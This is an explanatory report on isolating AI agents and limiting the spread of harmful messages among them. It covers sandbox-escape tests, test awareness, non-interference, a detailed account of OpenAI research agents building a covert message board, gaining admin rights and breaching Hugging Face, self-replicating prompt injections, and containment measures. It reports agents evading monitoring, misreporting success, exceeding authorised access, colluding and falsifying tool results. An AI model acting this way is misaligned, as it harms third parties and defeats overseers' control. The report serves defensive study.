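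Records of real work avoid this problem because nobody has planted any bait. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. She found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and of misrepresenting success in around another 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These aren't sandbox escapes, so the figures can't be compared with Siren's. Situations in which a serious escape would be both possible and useful are also rare in ordinary records, which is why people build tests like Siren.

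Test awareness is a harder problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore have occurred because a model behaved well when it thought it was being tested. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

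Suspecting that its environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one case, according to InfoQ (2026), Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that a step it was considering would be improper on a live service, but dismissed the concern because it had concluded that the environment was simulated. It had reached that conclusion partly because the system's date was in 2026.

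In another of the incidents, an internal research prototype did roughly the reverse. It broke into an outside application while looking for its target, then stopped after working out that the account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise. Beliefs about what was real seem to have mattered in both cases. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks its restraint is being tested, and less reason if it thinks the victims are imaginary. A test could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what kind of test the model believes it is taking. AISI has mixed evidence about whether the agent in its own incident believed it was in a fictional scenario.

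It is difficult to solve this problem by making tests indistinguishable from real work. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out that it is running at a government testing institute needs little more information to infer that it is being tested.

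### What a low rate means over many runs

Even if a misuse rate of 1% were exactly right, it would apply to a single run, and companies run agents many times. If each run has a probability *p* of misuse and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to some of the Siren rates, counting only runs in which the sandbox has a gap and there is something tempting outside.

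| Misuse rate per tempting run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Mythos 5 with all three mitigations) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.6% (lowest recent rate without mitigations) | 6% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 1.6% (highest recent rate without mitigations) | 15% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 25.8% (Mythos 5 without mitigations) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Agents may still misuse access at a low rate even if a test finds no misuse. If Anthropic tried the combined mitigations on 1,700 scenarios and saw no misuse, the true rate in such scenarios could still be nearly 0.18%, by the same reasoning that applies to an oracle's spot-checked answers. At that rate, a thousand tempting runs would produce almost two misuses on average. The real uncertainty is wider because the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they aren't 1,700 independent tests.

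The number of tempting runs matters just as much. A company that runs agents a million times a month, with a gap and some bait in one run out of a thousand, would have a thousand tempting runs. At the recent models' rates, it should expect 6 to 16 misuses a month, compared with 258 at Mythos 5's rate. It should also expect its agents to reach outside their boundaries 210 to 320 times. Fixing nine-tenths of the gaps would cut all of these numbers by nine-tenths, whichever model the company used and whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

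The choice of denominator can make an incident rate look reassuring. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did, from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed the set of transcripts that contained a fourth. After finding the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is less than one in a hundred million, but most of those runs probably never gave the model an opportunity to cross a boundary.

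A company also has to consider how much harm one misuse could do. Sixteen agents a month borrowing a password to finish a backup might be tolerable, but a single successful attack on widely used software would not be.

Finally, the formula assumes that runs are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a single misconfigured task could lead hundreds of agents to cross a boundary at once. Agents can also influence one another directly. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. Agents did the same on a far larger scale in an incident at OpenAI that month.

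## Keeping agents separate from one another

Putting each agent in its own sandbox separates it from the computer it runs on, but not necessarily from other agents. If a thousand agents can all write to one file store, they can use it to pass messages, hand over stolen passwords or damage one another's work without breaking out of their sandboxes. Whether or not anyone planned it, they are then a population, meaning many agents running at once that can affect one another. Large deployments usually have several shared resources, which are services, stores or caches that more than one agent can use, because separate copies cost money.

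Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three different agents on one machine, each in its own gVisor sandbox. The agents shared a chat server and a model server, which were also sandboxed. Perot and Chen included the chat server so that the agents could talk to one another. If they had wanted to keep the agents apart, the sandboxes would not have stopped one agent from sending another instructions through the chat. The shared model server could also link the agents more subtly, since a long request from one might make the others wait.

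### Non-interference

Computer security has a precise standard for this kind of separation, called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. One agent does not interfere with another if nothing it does affects what the other can observe. Suppose agents A and B share a system. Let *O*(*w*) be everything B can observe after a sequence of actions *w*, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with all of A's actions removed. A does not interfere with B if *O*(*w*) = *O*(*w*′) for every *w*.

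A can interfere with B without trying to send a message, and B doesn't have to understand what it observes. The condition covers every possible sequence of actions, so whether it holds doesn't depend on how well the models behave.

Non-interference can hold in one direction without holding in the other. For example, an operator might want a testing agent to see a coding agent's program without the coding agent seeing the tests. Complete separation requires non-interference in both directions for every pair, which for 1,200 agents means 1,438,800 checks. It is much easier to list the shared resources, of which there may be only a dozen, and ask what one agent can change in each that another could notice.

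Suppose agents A and B share a cache of software packages that keeps a copy of everything they download. If A downloads an obscure package, B will get it faster afterwards and may also see it listed in the cache. B would have observed something different without A's download, so the cache fails the test even though A used it as intended. Two cooperating agents could use this to send a bit, much as Lampson's program did by holding a file open or leaving it closed. The operator can prevent this by filling the cache in advance and not letting any request change its contents.

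A shared log can be acceptable if agents only write to it and only the operators read it. Even then, one agent could fill the disk and leave no room for another's entries, so each agent needs its own storage limit. If the agents can also read the log, they can use it to send each other messages. Making it append-only, like the ledger in the Airlock design, prevents agents from altering old records but doesn't stop them from reading new ones.

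A web page that both agents can read and neither can change also passes. Its content may change constantly, as a news site's does, as long as A doesn't cause the changes. The page fails if agents can post comments on it, which is roughly how the agent in AISI's test reached later agents. Even an agent with read-only permission can sometimes leave a note. If a page lists the addresses visitors have requested, the agent can request an address that contains the note.

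Almost no shared hardware passes the strictest version of the test, because of timing channels like the one Lampson described. The importance of these channels depends on how much data the agents send. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes to send, while 70,000 messages of 100 characters each would take more than a year and a half. An operator who can't eliminate timing channels can still prevent most conversation by removing every place where one agent can write and another can read.

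### The software store at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its research agents in separate containers, one for each run. It intended the agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI hosted a store of software packages using Artifactory. The store fetched new packages over its own internet connection, so the agents could get them without connecting to the internet themselves.

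According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many runs shared a credential that let them write to the store, so the agents didn't have to break into anything to leave each other messages. The table shows what happened between May and July 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it | No known response |
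| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the store | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store and probed the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store | Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |
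| 5–6 July | | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Agents re-established the board and regained internet access | OpenAI had approved the restart of hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |

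On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, 69 days after the first note and 55 days after its staff first saw the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The people who responded on 27 June traced the alert to a hacking test and saw that its agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way through the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design. The message board was a better warning sign than the traffic, since agents working on separate tasks had no legitimate reason to message each other.

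By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen the board, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about it or didn't grasp its importance. They treated the problem as a server break-in. They blocked the route to administrator rights, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. These repairs were sensible, but agents could still create entries in the store that other agents could read. On 8 July, agents put messages in folder names instead of files. The rebuilt store failed the non-interference test in much the same way as the old one.

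The repairs also left the model unchanged. During the weeks when the first board existed, OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack. In one of the training runs that contributed to it, unauthorised communication stayed at a roughly constant rate but became more serious, with agents increasingly sharing data they shouldn't have. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The rewards for earlier agents' behaviour changed the model that later agents ran on, a second form of influence that erasing the store couldn't undo.

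### What the agents gained by pooling their work

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the others had stopped running before it began, and more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board when it started took part.

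The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software using a particular flaw, and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

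The board let work continue after an agent's budget had run out. The agent that started the main board had a task it believed was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, received the first agent's notes and then coordinated hundreds of others. Developers often limit how long an agent can run or how much computing it can use. When agents can hand over their work, such a limit still restricts each agent but no longer restricts the project as a whole.

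The agents also divided the work. Some looked for software flaws, some searched for credentials, and others managed communication. The coordinating agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinating agent. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally made public, and posted them for everyone. The next day, after one agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others left their own projects to join in.

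An agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Several agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had stopped. This could help only the other agents, and it risked spoiling the results of the agents that did it. In similar experiments, some agents crashed or disabled their own runs.

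METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That seems likely, though METR had no isolated agents for comparison and found that much of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents also shared their mistakes. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a strict scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of their effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into defeating this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

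Impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to look for help. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test but 93% of those discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task some model had solved. Removing broken tasks would probably have kept many agents away from the board, but it would not have closed the channel, which agents had first used during training on entirely different tasks.

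Agents also adopted one another's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. METR quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

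Some agents left the board after deciding that the activity was unethical, and one blocked a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. An isolated agent that hesitates might stop, but one on the board could find hundreds of others telling it to continue.

METR's account is the best independent evidence available, but METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The researchers caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motives, because the messages survive in a copy of the store.

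### Removing what agents share

Operators can make a shared store read-only or give each agent a private copy. A single read-only store uses few resources, but it has to contain everything the agents will need. The first note on the OpenAI board came from an agent that was missing a file, so an incomplete store can lead agents to look for a way around the restriction. Operators must also fill the store in advance so that requests can't change it. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) recommends filling a local store in advance for one common programming tool, simply because online downloads time out or get refused.

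Private copies let agents make changes that others can't see. Full copies of a 200-gigabyte store for 1,200 agents would take 240 terabytes, but a computer can keep one read-only original and record only each agent's changes. If every agent changed one gigabyte, the total would be about 1.4 terabytes. Agents with private copies can't reuse one another's downloads, and security updates have to reach every copy still in use.

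A stricter rule is that agents share no writable state. They can still deliver results to a place that only the operators can read. Agents then duplicate work, because one agent can't reuse a program that another has built or learn that an approach has failed. For some research, this separation is also an advantage. If a test is supposed to measure what one agent can do, help from 1,200 others makes the result meaningless.

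The rule has to cover places that agents can change indirectly. During the OpenAI incident, a run replaced a trusted program in the store's cache with its own software. Any agent that then requested the program could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but an agent could have used the shared cache to take over another run without using messages to influence that run's model.

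Separate credentials mainly help an operator trace which agent did what and shut out one agent without disrupting the rest. They also let the operator give each agent different permissions. Issuing and revoking them for tens of thousands of runs requires an automated system, which also has to be secured. Separate credentials don't separate agents by themselves, because agents with different passwords can still write to the same board. OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5–6 July, and the board was back by 8 July.

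The lack of reliable identities caused problems for the agents themselves. After one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents that had posted keys for this purpose by the end of 13 July.

### Fresh environments and their price

Starting every run in a fresh environment prevents an agent from finding what earlier agents left behind. OpenAI gave each run a new container, but the store persisted between runs. On 19 July, agents powered by a different research model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need to communicate with the earlier agents. A fresh environment therefore has to include every service that keeps data, or at least erase what the previous run wrote.

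Separate sandboxes seem practical even in very large numbers. Tan and colleagues at Tencent run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks. At first, 85.18% of the tasks ran correctly in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the engineers fixed compatibility problems, gVisor reached 86.91%. The remaining difference is probably due to chance, since some tests fail at random.

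The comparison measured only whether programs worked, not their speed or the sandbox's resistance to attack. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that gVisor slows system calls, which made some badly timed tests fail more often. They chose it partly because it was much cheaper than microVMs, which they say need dedicated physical machines. After the incident, OpenAI chose the more expensive option and required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment.

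Fresh environments also remove an agent's memory. This doesn't matter in a test that should start from the same point each time, but an agent that spends weeks on one project needs its earlier notes. An operator can save those notes and return them only to that agent, but must keep them in private storage. Any malicious instruction the agent has copied into the notes will also return.

### Comparing logs across agents

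A record of one agent's actions may look harmless even when the pattern across many agents doesn't. One agent might create an oddly named folder by mistake, but if hundreds of agents read that folder and create similar ones, they are probably communicating. To detect this, an operator needs to know which run wrote each entry in a shared resource and which runs later read it. Any such link between agents that should be separate deserves an explanation, whatever the entry contains.

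Working out afterwards what the agents did is much more expensive. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Most of the transcripts were missing some activity, and about 7% contained tool results that agents had falsified, though METR saw only small-scale tests of this technique. Routine monitoring can be far less thorough and still be useful, provided agents can't alter the logs.

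An operator can also test separation before running anything important. One run writes a unique marker everywhere it can, and a second run searches everything it can read. If the second run finds the marker, the two aren't separate. The test takes little effort and could have exposed the board at OpenAI in its first form. It has to be repeated whenever the system changes, and it can't prove non-interference because it finds only the channels that someone thought to search.

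### OpenAI's changes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. It disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It blocked the environment's access to the store and later removed the store from the environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model.

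OpenAI's longer-term plan covers both the sandboxes and the services around them. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services so that agents can't use them to get around these controls. High-risk agents may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service that certain tasks need. If many agents use that cache, it will have to pass the same test as the old store.

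OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is drafting rules for when to escalate a warning, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers. Had such a rule been in place and followed in May, staff would have treated the sighting as an incident.

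OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the monitor may do worse on a different one. The alert would also have come roughly two months after the first note.

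These measures were expensive and caused delays. OpenAI paused a form of training on its latest models while it strengthened its systems, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company reports substantial engineering work and "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Axios reports that it also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Some of the expense and delay came from rebuilding systems in a hurry and from work on the models' behaviour, so separation would probably be less expensive and cause less delay for a developer that planned for it from the start.

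OpenAI still trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another through an official tool. An operator can keep one team of these agents separate from another, but agents within a team must influence each other to be useful, so non-interference is the wrong standard for them. A harmful instruction that reaches one agent can spread to the rest of its team through the tool, even when the tool is working as intended.

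## Slowing and stopping spread through a population of agents

Suppose the company with the online shop now has a team of agents maintaining its website. A coordinator assigns repairs, some agents write code, others test it, and they all exchange messages. The agents couldn't work together if the company closed the channels between them, so it has to make sure a bad message reaches few agents and soon stops spreading.

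### What passes from agent to agent

An instruction can spread if it tells the agent reading it to repeat it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found such prompt injections in simulated environments. In the simplest case, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an assistant to answer an email, and the assistant copied a hidden instruction from the email into its reply. Other examples involved files and the workplace chat service Slack. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.5 and one based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI has seen no such case outside its training environments and now trains new models to resist these injections.

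An error can spread without any attacker. If a testing agent wrongly reports that a payment bug is fixed, the coordinator may close the task and other agents may build on the faulty code, each repeating the claim without any intent to deceive.

Agents can also adopt a harmful goal from earlier work. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, using 20 scenarios on matters such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. An agent received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a record of earlier work that stopped just before the prohibited step, followed by the word "Continue". Across four models, agents did the prohibited thing in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks, 10–90% of the direct requests and 40–95% of the unfinished jobs. One DeepSeek model did it in 40% of direct requests and 85% of unfinished jobs.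 An agent that rarely does something harmful on its own may therefore still do it when continuing earlier work.

The experiment may overstate how easily this happens between real agents. The researchers wrote the records with a model modified to refuse less and presented them as the agent's own earlier work. A message from another agent might influence it less. Wu and colleagues also ran each scenario only once per condition, so finding no harm in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 14%.

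In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) cites OpenAI's finding as one sign that the year's incidents may be a small part of a larger problem, though he notes that nobody has seen a self-replicating injection in the wild. A self-spreading program has to get into a machine, run there, copy itself and find the next machine. Deployed assistants make the equivalent steps possible for injected text. An email assistant, for example, reads text from strangers, may act on it, can include it in its own messages and has an address book. If the assistant also has a memory, the text can stay there until the assistant next sends a message.

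Users want all these features, so developers can't simply patch them out. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) warns that giving agents access to email, calendars and company platforms creates "highways for malware propagation". Of the conditions for spread, reliability is the least certain, because each assistant along the way has to obey the message and copy it. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack reached 60–80% of assistants, in chains of up to eight steps, even though the assistants were connected only by documents their users shared. Strict egress control would have removed the attack's main route.

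### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a number called *R*, which can also describe the spread of a message between agents. Here *R* is the average number of other agents that each affected agent causes to adopt the message and pass it on. If an affected agent reaches *n* others, and each adopts the message and passes it on with probability *p*, then *R* = *n* × *p*.

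Suppose, with invented numbers, that each affected agent reaches 40 others and that *p* is 5%. *R* is then 2, so the number of newly affected agents doubles each round. Starting from one agent, the total after *k* rounds is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, which is 1,023 after nine rounds and 2,047 after ten. The message would therefore affect more than 1,200 agents within ten rounds if it never ran out of new agents to reach.

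If each affected agent reaches only 8 others, *R* falls to 0.4. The average number of agents affected, including the first, is then 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. The agents are just as easy to persuade as before, but the message usually dies out before it spreads far.

The same formula gives an average of 5 agents when *R* is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. An operator who has only just brought *R* below 1 therefore has little room for error in estimating it.

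Wu and colleagues use a more detailed version of this model. It implies that making agents less likely to start something harmful reduces the number of outbreaks but not *R*, so each outbreak can still grow as large as before.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) tested how the number of links affects spread among six copies of grok-4.3. The researchers gave one copy a false claim and let it communicate with two, four or all five of the others. Over 36 tasks, it directly misled an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 agents respectively. In each case, a third of the agents that heard the claim adopted it, so the number misled rose in proportion to the number reached, as the simple model predicts.

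Niu and colleagues let the claim spread further on 12 of the tasks. On average, it misled 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. Even with *R* above 1, it didn't mislead every agent. Six agents are too few for exponential growth, so a network of hundreds would be a better test. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) provides some further support for this kind of model, which it fitted to the adoption of a planted codeword in star-shaped, chain-shaped and fully connected networks.

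### What the model leaves out

Real populations run out of new agents to persuade. If each affected agent messages 40 random agents out of 1,200, a growing share of the messages goes to agents that are already affected. If *R* starts at 2, an outbreak that takes hold levels off at about 80% of the population.

An outbreak can die out by chance in the first few rounds. Even when *R* is 2, the first agent has a 13% chance of persuading nobody, and about 19% of outbreaks die out by themselves. A few incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that *R* is below 1.

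Repeated exposure makes spread more likely than the model suggests. An agent that receives the same message from 14 others, with a 5% chance of adopting it each time, has a 51% chance of adopting it overall. The chance of adoption per message may also rise when many peers seem to agree, as it apparently did for some agents in the OpenAI incident.

The model's most dangerous simplification is probably that agents decide independently, because copies of the same AI model tend to react alike. An average adoption rate of 5% could mean that every message persuades one agent in 20, or that one message in 20 persuades every agent. In the latter case, limiting each agent to 8 contacts gives an average *R* of 0.4, but *R* is 8 for the message that works, which is the one an attacker would look for.

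Averages also hide well-connected agents. If a coordinator can message 1,199 others, at a 5% transmission rate it affects about 60 of them in one round, even if the rest have few contacts. It makes sense to protect such an agent first.

Wu and colleagues conclude that operators have to estimate *R* for each deployment rather than only test how often one agent obeys one message, because repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold.

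### Dividing agents into groups

A single space shared by 1,200 agents contains 719,400 possible pairs. If the operator divides the agents into 120 groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, for a total of 5,400, which is less than 1% of the original number. An affected agent can reach at most nine others, so *R* is at most 0.45 if *p* is 5%. If the groups are completely separate, a message can reach at most ten agents, even if every agent obeys it and however hostile the model is.

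Completely separate groups can't work on one project, though, and the links between groups affect spread far more than the number of groups does. If each group has a coordinator and all the coordinators share a chat room, the room adds 7,140 pairs, more than all the groups contain. Each coordinator can now reach 119 others, so *R* among the coordinators is about 6. If each coordinator could contact only two others, it would reach 11 agents, counting those in its own group, and *R* would be 0.55.

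Fewer links between agents also make it harder for useful information to spread. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked facts through networks with different layouts. With GPT 4.1 mini, 96–100% of the facts survived when agents could communicate directly, compared with 50% and 78% in two layouts that relied on intermediaries. GPT 4.1 mini is an old, small model, so newer ones may lose fewer facts. In tests with 4 to 100 agents, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that only fully connected networks consistently reached consensus.

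Niu and colleagues calculated when these two aims conflict. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another, and each decides by majority vote among itself and its contacts. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs 16 contacts. In their illustration, if a third of exposed agents adopt a false claim, 16 contacts give an *R* of 0.64, and the network stays below the threshold with up to 24 contacts. If two-thirds adopt it, 16 contacts give an *R* of 1.28, so no network can be both accurate enough and safe from outbreaks.

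They also simulated outbreaks, defined as a claim reaching at least 7 of the 32 agents. When a third of exposed agents adopted the claim, the chance of an outbreak rose from 4.6% with 16 contacts to 19.6% with 30. When two-thirds did, it rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so extra contacts probably improve accuracy less than this calculation assumes, which strengthens the case for fewer links.

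A rule about which agents may message which others works only if the infrastructure enforces it. Wu and colleagues checked mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, and found that its default setup put separate containers on the same network. They placed markers in one container and read them from another. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. An operator with similar defaults might divide its agents into 120 groups and still leave them all able to reach one another.

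### Messages with less room for instructions

The shop's testing agent could report each result as a test number and either "passed" or "failed". If the software between the agents rejects anything else, the report has almost no room for a hidden instruction. Anthropic suggests something similar for sub-agents, which another agent launches to handle part of a task. A sub-agent can read an untrusted web page and return structured facts, so the main agent never receives the page's raw text.

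The drawback is that agents can't report anything the designers didn't anticipate. A testing agent that notices customers' addresses in an error message would have no field for reporting this. A comments box would solve this but bring back the free text. The company could send the comments to a person instead, as long as there aren't too many to read.

A strict format doesn't guarantee accurate contents, since an affected tester can still report "passed" for a test that failed. Anthropic also warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's output more than raw web text because the output seems to come from within its own system, which would give a planted falsehood more influence.

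Agents can probably pass on facts more safely than proposed actions. When Wu and colleagues cut records of unfinished work short at various points, one GLM model took the prohibited action in 6 of 22 cases where the record ended with a complete action, and in none of 38 where it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. The format itself may not be the cause, since agents also followed complete actions written as ordinary text. A receiving agent should therefore work out its own next step, and the software should check that step against the agent's permissions.

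### Quotas on messages, spending and copies

A message quota can keep *R* low without restricting whom an agent may contact. Niu and colleagues proved that if each sender divides a fixed quota of deliveries among its contacts, and all agents are equally easy to persuade, *R* equals the quota times the adoption rate. In the earlier example, a quota of 8 deliveries would give an *R* of 0.4 whether an agent had 8 contacts or 1,199. The network's layout still affects the chance of a large outbreak. In simulations with *R* fixed at 1.2, this chance ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links.

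The quota has to count each delivery of a message, because a single post on a shared board can reach everyone. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents and more than 100,000 messages within a week of its creation, according to Krebs on Security (2026). That is roughly one message for every 15 agents, so even a quota of one post a day would hardly have restricted them, yet one popular post could reach thousands of agents.

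Limits on spending and copying need to cover an agent and all its descendants together. A cap of $10 per agent still allows 1,200 agents to spend $12,000, and every new copy adds another $10. If each agent may start two copies, the tenth generation has 1,024 agents. The company can keep total spending fixed by making each agent fund its copies from its own budget. In the OpenAI incident, agents got past individual limits by handing their unfinished work to others, so the company also needs a cap for the whole project.

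Quotas can block important messages along with harmful ones. A testing agent might find a serious security flaw after using up its allowance, so it should have a separate way to alert a person. Quotas also work only where someone can enforce them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a self-spreading program that runs freely downloadable models on the machines it takes over, so no AI company's limits apply to it.

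### Narrowing authority and revoking identities

A harmful instruction does less damage if the agents that receive it lack the permission to carry it out. CoSAI (2026) recommends that an agent delegating work pass on no more authority than it has. The shop's coordinator might be able to propose changes to the whole website but give a coding agent access to only one folder. That agent might let a helper read a single file, so that even a persuasive message couldn't get the helper to edit anything.

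Permissions also need to specify whose property an agent may act on. CoSAI describes an assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking while trying to book a class for its user. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking system, but nothing restricted it to its own user's reservations. Many services offer only permissions this coarse. CoSAI advises refusing the request if a service can't support the narrower limit, which is safe but leaves some delegated work undone.

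Even when every delegation correctly narrows permissions, agents can combine the permissions they have. One agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but not read the records. If they can message each other, they can leak the records together. The company therefore has to look at the combined permissions of all the agents that can communicate with each other. This is much easier for a group of ten than for 1,200, which is another reason to keep groups small.

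Separate identities also help, because the operator can revoke them one at a time. For each session, Anthropic's Cowork receives a token with less access than the user's own, which the company can revoke separately. CoSAI recommends short-lived credentials and notes that a fixed database password and a reusable network key increased the damage at Hugging Face.

Knowing who sent a message does not guarantee that the message is sound because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a recognised sender may itself be affected. Revoking that sender's credentials does nothing about the agents it has already persuaded. Exclusion fails altogether if the agent can register under a new name or use another agent's credentials, so the system that issues identities needs strong protection. A fault in that system could also lock out every agent at once.

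### Circuit breakers

Agents may exchange several messages in the time it takes a person to read one alert. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity, without waiting for a person, when a measured quantity passes a threshold. CoSAI recommends using one to suspend an agent whose access patterns look unusual. For a population, the quantity could be the number of agents repeating nearly identical text, or the rate at which agents start new copies.

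A short delay in halting the spread can greatly increase the number of agents affected. Suppose *R* is 2 and a breaker trips once 50 agents are affected. This happens in the fifth round, when the total reaches 63. If the halt takes three more rounds to take effect, the total is 511. If each round lasts a minute and a person takes ten minutes to answer the alert, the message will have reached most of the population by then.

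False alarms limit how sensitive a breaker can be. A check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate that runs hourly on each of 1,200 agents will produce about 29 false alarms a day. If every alarm stopped the whole population, the company would soon switch the breaker off. A single alarm should therefore halt only the agent that triggered it, and halting the whole population should require several related alarms.

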